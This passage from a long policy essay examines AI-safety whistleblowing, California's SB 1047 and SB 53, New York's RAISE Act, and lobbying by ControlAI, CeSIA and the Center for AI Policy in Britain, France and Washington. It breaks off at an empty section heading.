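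Ganz and Koch give a much higher figure, writing that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Those numbers closely match surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which count tips from customers and suppliers as well as employees. Most cases in these surveys involve people stealing from their own employer, who usually wants to know about it. The study by Dyck and his colleagues is a better guide to AI companies, because it concerns wrongdoing that a company's leaders may want to hide.

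Even fraud is an imperfect comparison, because it is illegal and leaves financial records, and investigators know how to prove it. An employee who warns that a model might help someone build a weapon is predicting something that may never happen. The evidence that employees find hidden wrongdoing probably applies to AI too, since they see things that outsiders can't. It is less certain that their reports would lead to action.

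### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. They included research in which some teenage girls said Instagram, which Facebook owned, made them feel worse about their bodies. She gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them that September, and filed complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors. In October she revealed her identity on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee. Facebook said she had taken the documents out of context.

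Her case resembles AI whistleblowing more closely than accounting fraud does, because much of what she described was harmful but legal. She presented it to the SEC as a possible breach of securities law, which gave her access to a regulator and to whistleblower protections.

Facebook had paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram in late September, about two weeks after the *Journal* reported on the research. The timing suggests the leak had an effect, but the attorneys general of 44 states and territories had already asked the company to drop the plans in May.

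In the United States, Haugen's disclosures helped inspire the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed 91 to 3 in July 2024. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in October 2023 over harm to children, after an investigation they had announced within weeks of her testimony.

Haugen testified to a committee of the British Parliament in October 2021 and to the European Parliament that November. Before she went public, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act, in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of its Online Safety Bill, in May 2021. The EU adopted its law in 2022, and Britain's became law in 2023. Her evidence from inside a company probably strengthened legislators' case for strict rules. In the United States, where no comparable bill was close to passing, her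 unusually well-documented disclosure did not lead to a federal law in the next three years.

Haugen had already left Facebook when the articles appeared, so the company could not fire her, and she had lawyers from a non-profit that supports whistleblowers. Others have had a harder time. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after she protested against a colleague's dismissal. She later said she had been terrified of never working in technology again, though she found work at Hugging Face. Whistleblowers at Meta have faced years of unemployment and financial hardship, according to San Francisco Public Press's account of a Washington Post investigation.

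### Use of the new AI channels

There are no public figures yet on how many people have used SB 53's protections or the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregate information about covered employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. Companies do not have to publish how many reports they receive through their internal channels.

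Survey evidence is also limited. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by AIWI, Koch's organisation, in which every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people responded, and staff who distrust the authorities may have been more likely to take part.

The respondents have some grounds for doubt. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, but LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. In the pathogen example, the risk assessor could make a fully protected report and the office could fully agree with it. The office could pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but might have no power to stop the release.

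## The campaigns for California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California came close to banning the release of AI models as dangerous as the one in the pathogen example. The Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that was backed by two of the groups that had campaigned for SB 1047. The two campaigns are a good test of what safety groups can achieve by lobbying for a specific law.

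### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, the bill required a developer to adopt a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and take reasonable precautions. If the risk was still unreasonable, it could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

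The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

If a model caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

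### Who backed the bill and who fought it

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the campaigning arm of the non-profit that published the extinction statement in 2023. The three sponsors later issued a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

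OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement from the same campaigners who sought the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate such risks. Other opponents worried that the original developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, might be liable for what strangers did with them.

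In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 only if Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than enforce particular precautions in advance, and it objected to a new regulator. In August Wiener restricted the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and gave a smaller role to a Board of Frontier Models (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

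Anthropic's letter probably influenced the amendments, which followed within weeks and matched several of its requests. But other critics had asked for some of the same changes, and Wiener also needed votes in the Assembly. He gave up part of the bill's power to prevent harm, and Anthropic responded with a second, hesitant letter.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, many of them publicly contradicting their own employers. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both signed the "Right to Warn" letter, had already criticised OpenAI's opposition in a letter, pointing out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. These letters showed that the industry was divided, but Newsom still vetoed the bill.

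### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give people a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

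Newsom rejected two common arguments against the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

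Newsom's objection to regulating models by size can't have been decisive, because SB 53 has the same flaw. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom wasn't necessarily being inconsistent, since a badly drawn threshold does less damage in a disclosure law than in one that can block a product. But he probably cared more about the burden on companies than his veto message suggested.

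### From the expert group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li, a prominent computer scientist, had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for the industry to dismiss the group as acting for the bill's supporters.

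The final report came out in June 2025 and did not endorse any bill. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safeguards, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It argued partly from the history of tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. The report also called for independent assessment of AI models, because disclosure can only reveal what developers know.

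Wiener's SB 53 began as a modest bill dealing with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate had already passed it 37 to 0 in May. After the report, he added duties for developers. The Assembly passed the final version 45 to 7 on 12 September (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025), and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

Under the final law, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default. Developers that reach the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties.

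The table compares SB 1047, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 with the Assembly committee's proposed amendments, and the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
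| Safety plan | Must include specified safeguards | The company chooses the safeguards, publishes the plan and follows it | As in the July draft |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal, but the company must publish its reasons | Legal, but the company must publish a report |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | The developer must say whether it can | No requirement |
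| Independent audits | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | As in the July draft |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing costs, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million, or $10 million for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models and the Attorney General | The Attorney General | The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General |

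### What disappeared between July and September

The July draft set a limit of $1 million for a company's first knowing violation that created a risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and $10 million for a repeat violation. The final law sets the limit at $1 million in both cases, which removes the extra deterrent for repeat offenders. People often describe this change as a cut from $10 million to $1 million for catastrophic violations, but that is accurate only for repeat violations.

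SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very little for the companies it applies to. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the law's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. A company that expects to gain $50 million by releasing a model a month early would still be $49 million ahead after paying the fine for one violation. Damage to its reputation or a separate lawsuit might deter it more.

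The loss of audits probably matters more than the fine. An auditor would have had access to a company's internal records, reported whether it had followed its own plan, and sent a summary to the Attorney General. Without auditors, the state depends largely on what companies and whistleblowers choose to tell it. The argument for waiting until 2030 was that few qualified AI auditors existed yet. The July draft already allowed for that delay, so the shortage was hardly a reason to drop the requirement. Newsom's experts had recommended independent assessment.

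Several smaller changes also reduced what the public or the state would learn. The July draft required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, but the final law only requires them to send summaries to the state. Developers would also have had to report any theft of a model's files, while the final law requires a report only if the theft causes harm. The final law also dropped a requirement that developers tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed a danger threshold they had set.

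The final law is also harder to update. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, because more efficient training might allow companies to build dangerous models with less computing power. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the Legislature has to pass them.

Although other amendments weakened the bill, one strengthened it. In July the committee lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the lower figure remained in the final version.

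### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It still preferred federal rules, but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. The endorsement gave Newsom a frontier developer's clear support, which he had not had in 2024, and may have made the bill easier to sign.

Anthropic's endorsement came three days after the last major amendments, so it can't have caused them, although the company may have talked to legislators earlier. Anthropic's influence is easier to see in July, when the committee added the $100 million revenue threshold to spare small start-ups and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. Lawmakers later raised the threshold to $500 million.

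TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed even the final version. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said developers would waste time on hypothetical dangers. It also criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was no longer in the bill.

Before the bill passed, OpenAI urged Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other big developers from the most important requirements. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments to harmonise it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates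 with subpoenas*. Whether the proposal would have amounted to an exemption in practice depends on how demanding those other standards were.

### A workable law or a weak one

Supporters can reasonably say that SB 1047's defeat led to SB 53. Newsom set up the working group after vetoing SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report. State documents record each step, so this causal claim is unusually well supported for one about AI lobbying. Without the campaign for SB 1047, Wiener would probably have had no expert report to build on.

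The campaign for SB 53 also had a broader coalition. Its supporters included trade unions, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, as well as AI safety organisations. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Critics can reply that the safety groups won a law by giving up most of what they had wanted. SB 1047 would have required companies to take precautions, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe the precautions they have chosen. To reassure moderates, SB 53's supporters told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", but this also supports the critics' case that the law changes little.

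That criticism overlooks that SB 53 makes a voluntary promise enforceable once a company puts it in its framework, and that the company can be fined for breaking it before anybody is hurt. SB 1047's largest penalties applied only after harm or when a threat was imminent. However, a company can protect itself under SB 53 by making vaguer promises.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates this problem. Calvin rejected OpenAI's defence that its framework was ambiguous. The disputed safeguards depended on whether a model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests, according to Fortune (2026). An independent auditor could have examined those tests and told the Attorney General whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

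SB 53 is therefore useful for making information available but does little for safety. A limited law is still better than a vetoed one, and nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed a bill with audits and larger fines, because the Legislature removed those provisions before the bill reached him.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's experience suggests that governors were an obstacle to large fines. In June 2025 the state legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

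The RAISE Act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days. SB 53 may have made a second state law easier to pass by serving as a model, but it also gave companies a weaker standard to cite. In 2026 Bores lost his race for Congress and Wiener won his.

### The subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project

Encode had three full-time employees in 2025. That August, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Encode received one too. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI wanted, among other things, all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which was still before the Legislature at the time.

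OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk over its plan to restructure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised fair questions about whether the group was working with an OpenAI competitor. He described the subpoenas and their delivery by a sheriff's deputy as standard procedure. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

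The Midas Project was an even smaller target. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee when a man brought legal documents to his door on 19 August. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. A former employee who had criticised OpenAI in confidence would have had good reason to worry about the request.

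Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk and funding, but it is a less convincing reason to demand messages about a state safety bill. OpenAI could argue that the messages might have revealed a rival's involvement. Some people inside the company were also uncomfortable, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

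Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October Calvin had heard nothing more from OpenAI. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but he called the period the most stressful of his professional life. He kept most of the story private until Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from it. OpenAI can afford to make such a demand far more easily than a group with one or three employees can afford to answer it.

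### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, so it could still undo what campaigners won in California. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also asked Congress for legislation.

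In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper thinks these could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, the third state to pass one (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In exchange, the draft would create federal rules for frontier models and protect whistleblowers.

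The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal proposal so far but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted it to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies stronger powers.

A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Safety groups would lose SB 53 but regain something close to the central idea of SB 1047 at the national level. That could be a very good trade, but a bad one if the government didn't use its new power.

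By early December 2026 Congress had not passed either proposal, and SB 53 remained in force. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but that any bill has to get past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for a modest compromise.

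In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A state can sue for misleading the public under ordinary consumer law, so overriding SB 53 would not necessarily end cases like this one.

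## Briefing legislators and officials in Britain, France and Washington

The groups behind SB 1047 and SB 53 had a state senator ready to carry their bills, but most small safety groups start without such an ally. Three non-profits have tried to persuade legislators and officials directly, without election money or inside knowledge of any AI model. ControlAI, in London, asks legislators to publicly declare that AI could cause human extinction. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, mostly sends private notes to a few government advisers. The Center for AI Policy, in Washington, briefed congressional staff for two years and closed in 2025 when its money ran out.

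### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI wants to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. It began approaching British parliamentarians in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Two of its staff usually meet an MP or peer, explain the risk and ask for a signature on a three-paragraph statement. The statement cites the scientists and chief executives who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signatories warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

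Labour had made that promise in its election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting party policy. More than a year after the election, the government still hadn't introduced a bill, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, gave most of the briefings. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told her that nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it, but ControlAI kept the word. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first few signatures were the hardest to get, but that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain that they could "go home very aware and still not know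 what to do". García Martínez now suggests next steps much earlier in the conversation.

García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, according to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), counted more than 110 supporters by January. By 5 May there were 125, with 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting.

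García Martínez says interest also grew because AI tools had begun producing sexualised fake images on a large scale and because AI was visibly improving.

### From signatures to a bill

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In the first, on 8 January, a peer urged the government to recognise an extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium. He began his speech by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is unusually direct evidence of a lobbying group's part in a debate. The government made no commitment. A minister told peers that month, "We do not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" (Westminster Brief).

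Another group, PauseAI UK (2026), campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. It told Parliament that it had helped organise a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and had coordinated a letter signed by more than 60 politicians. Some parliamentarians probably heard from both groups, so the change of mood can't be credited to ControlAI alone.

On 18 March 2026 Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that was reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously weaken national security or cause severe harm to human life. It would also require the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.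 The Commons had not considered it by early May.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment's definition of superintelligence could be the first in law anywhere. It covers AI systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Because the definition is based on what a system could do to a country, a regulator might not know whether a system met it until somebody had built it.

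A law against building superintelligence therefore has to cover earlier steps too, and ControlAI's own bill does. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it wrote the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and presented a full draft to the Prime Minister's office. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK, let the state monitor and restrict its precursors, create new crimes with large fines or prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

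The international duty probably matters most, because a ban that applied only in Britain would leave the companies most likely to build superintelligence free to do so in their own countries. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models.

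### Why the bill is unlikely to become law

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a legislator rather than the government. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and leaves only a limited number of Fridays for such bills. Each one must pass several stages in both Houses, and an opponent can talk until the time for debate runs out. If the parliamentary session ends before the bill has passed, it fails. In practice, a private member's bill needs the government to support it, or at least not oppose it.

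Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had already tried this with a broader bill on AI regulation. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, a formality without debate, on 4 March 2025.

The government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. It said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and got the same answer (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without government support, the bill has very little chance of passing. In October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks to address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead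 the world on frontier AI safety*).

ControlAI's larger total of 125 signatures can overstate support for the bill, because the statement asks for "binding regulation" and doesn't mention a ban. García Martínez writes that ControlAI went on to argue for a ban once parliamentarians understood the problem better. The 70 or so who wrote to Burnham are a better measure of how many will ask for a ban.

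Members often propose bills like this to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. Sobel had argued in July that legislation would "compel the government to reckon with the threats". The bill did make the government state a position, which ministers had avoided doing in January.

### How ControlAI compares with other British campaigns

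In 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI, which had gathered 125 parliamentarians' signatures in 16 months, with eight other British campaigns on subjects ranging from climate change to Palestine. They looked at how many people each campaign recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on it. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, recruiting about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three people working on Parliament. They also argued that it began without the other campaigns' advantages, such as founders with political connections, celebrity supporters or existing public concern.

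Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff. They recommend that donors give more money to ControlAI, which commented on their draft. They disclose all this and published their figures for others to criticise. The table uses those figures for the campaigns that are easiest to compare. An extra row leaves out ControlAI's supporters in the devolved legislatures.

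| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per year for each of these staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
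| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI still does well in the Westminster row, but it no longer stands out. Zero Hour may have been just as efficient with its paid staff, though it also had many volunteers. The People's Pledge counted only MPs and was far ahead on that measure, since ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months. lgonza's count starts in December 2024, but García Martínez writes that the briefings and requests for signatures began in September. Counting from then, over 20 months, ControlAI's rate falls from 94 a year to 75.

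ControlAI also probably had some earlier political support to build on. In 2023 a British prime minister had read the extinction statement aloud in a speech, and Labour had since promised regulation. But ControlAI's request was much stranger than Zero Hour's, because Parliament had already passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target by the time Zero Hour began.

The bigger problem is that signatures are a campaign's output and don't show whether it changed policy. In the Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth ran from 2005, MPs showed support by signing a Commons motion, which takes little effort. The government still announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and it became law in 2008. But the campaign also had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, so ministers could see that voters cared. ControlAI's British subscribers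 had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and ControlAI thinks these produced five to ten of its signatures. lgonza and the co-author accept that many campaigns stall between winning support in Parliament and changing the law.

### CeSIA's private work in Paris

CeSIA's co-founder, who writes as Charbel-Raphael, is often asked whether CeSIA should copy ControlAI, and he leans towards no. He argues that in France the people worth persuading work for the President, the Prime Minister and a few ministries, and that only two or three of them matter for AI.

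Charbel-Raphael (2026) argues in *The invisible side of AI governance* that lobbying legislators is less effective in France than in Britain. A British prime minister comes from Parliament and depends on its support, so pressure from ordinary MPs can force a government to act. French voters elect their President directly, and the President appoints a prime minister who usually isn't a member of parliament. The main AI law that applies in France, the AI Act, comes from the EU. The decisions left to France are mostly made by the executive, such as what the French AI safety institute works on or what France asks for at the G7, a group of large rich democracies. International bodies have no parliament to lobby. Charbel-Raphael says he would put a third of his staff on parliamentary work if he had three times as many people.

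The choice of target also affects how a lobbyist behaves. Charbel-Raphael uses the term "bazooka" for bringing urgent talking points to a meeting and ignoring what the official needs. This may work in a parliament, where there are hundreds of other members to try after a bad meeting. In a ministry, it can ruin the relationship with one of the few people who matter, and they all know each other. He recommends finding out what an adviser is working on that month and helping with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Weeks or months later, the adviser may call with a question about that risk.

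About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. According to Charbel-Raphael, CeSIA helped get questions on whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk into a G7 questionnaire for AI developers. It also drafted a section on dangerous AI behaviour for a UNESCO report on "red lines", or things that AI should never do. An earlier draft of the report had covered only how people use AI.

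Outsiders can read the questionnaire and, once UNESCO publishes it, the report, but they will not be able to see who suggested the wording or whether somebody else would have. A commenter on Charbel-Raphael's *The invisible side of AI governance*, who works closely with French AI policy groups, made a similar objection. The commenter doubted that CeSIA deserved the credit for some of the results, but worried more about quality. People criticise a published report if it is poor, but an adviser who receives a poor private memo may just stop answering, and every other safety group then loses the contact without knowing why.

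Charbel-Raphael accepted part of this and edited the post to say that CeSIA had not attended most of the important meetings he listed. He also concedes that advisers who want to stay welcome are tempted to say only what their listeners want to hear. In a companion piece, *The current bottleneck is political will*, he tells readers to discount his case for policy work because he runs an organisation that does it.

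The more serious weakness is that this access, he says, "most likely evaporates on election day". France is due to elect a president in April 2027, and Emmanuel Macron can't stand again. A new president will bring new advisers, and CeSIA may have to start over with people who have never heard of it.

### The Center for AI Policy and its closure

The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, focused on Congress because it thought only Congress could both overrule the largest companies and make lasting decisions. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI that would have independent auditors evaluate the models and give the government emergency powers. It also drafted more modest bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning by frontier developers.

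In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers. It also ran eight briefings in Congress, which reached more than 150 staffers. Its executive director guessed that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, one half-hour meeting could double the attention an office gave the subject.

A former employee who wrote about the closure said that nobody really knows whether any of this made a difference. The clearest results were changes to three offices' draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. The Center publicly supported about a dozen bills, and three sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress who had promised to make AI safety a priority. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI companies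 about their security commitments in words close to the Center's own. This is evidence that the Center influenced what offices wrote, but not that it changed any law. Congress passes only a small fraction of the bills its members introduce.

The Center closed because it couldn't raise enough money to continue. The former employee blamed both the Center and its potential funders. The Center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The funders worried that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. Some also feared that a weak group would take up time that officials could give to better ones.

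The former employee thought these worries were reasonable but that funders had set the bar too high. By a very rough estimate, direct lobbying received about $20 million of the $800 million that donors spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%. Tax rules explain part of the gap, because donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) and many foundations can't make them. Funders also tend to have research backgrounds and to prefer projects with quick, visible results.

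This account comes from somebody who wanted donors to spend more on lobbying and had an obvious reason to blame the funders. It is more believable because the writer shifted more of the blame to the Center after talking to people who knew the funders' views. At least one large funder of AI safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had backed the Center more than once, so not all funders opposed lobbying.

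ControlAI could show donors a list of names that grew every month, an advantage that had little to do with persuading anyone in Parliament. The Center had spent much of its effort on staffers, who don't sign public statements, and on wording in drafts that might never reach a vote. A funder could easily have concluded that ControlAI was achieving more, though neither organisation had changed a law.

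On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to prohibit superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI had by then expanded to the United States. By May, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee there, it had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices. This lobbying may have helped prompt the bill, but Sanders was also reacting to powerful new models that their developers admitted they might not be able to control. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far against a Republican majority and the Trump administration.

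### Legislature or executive

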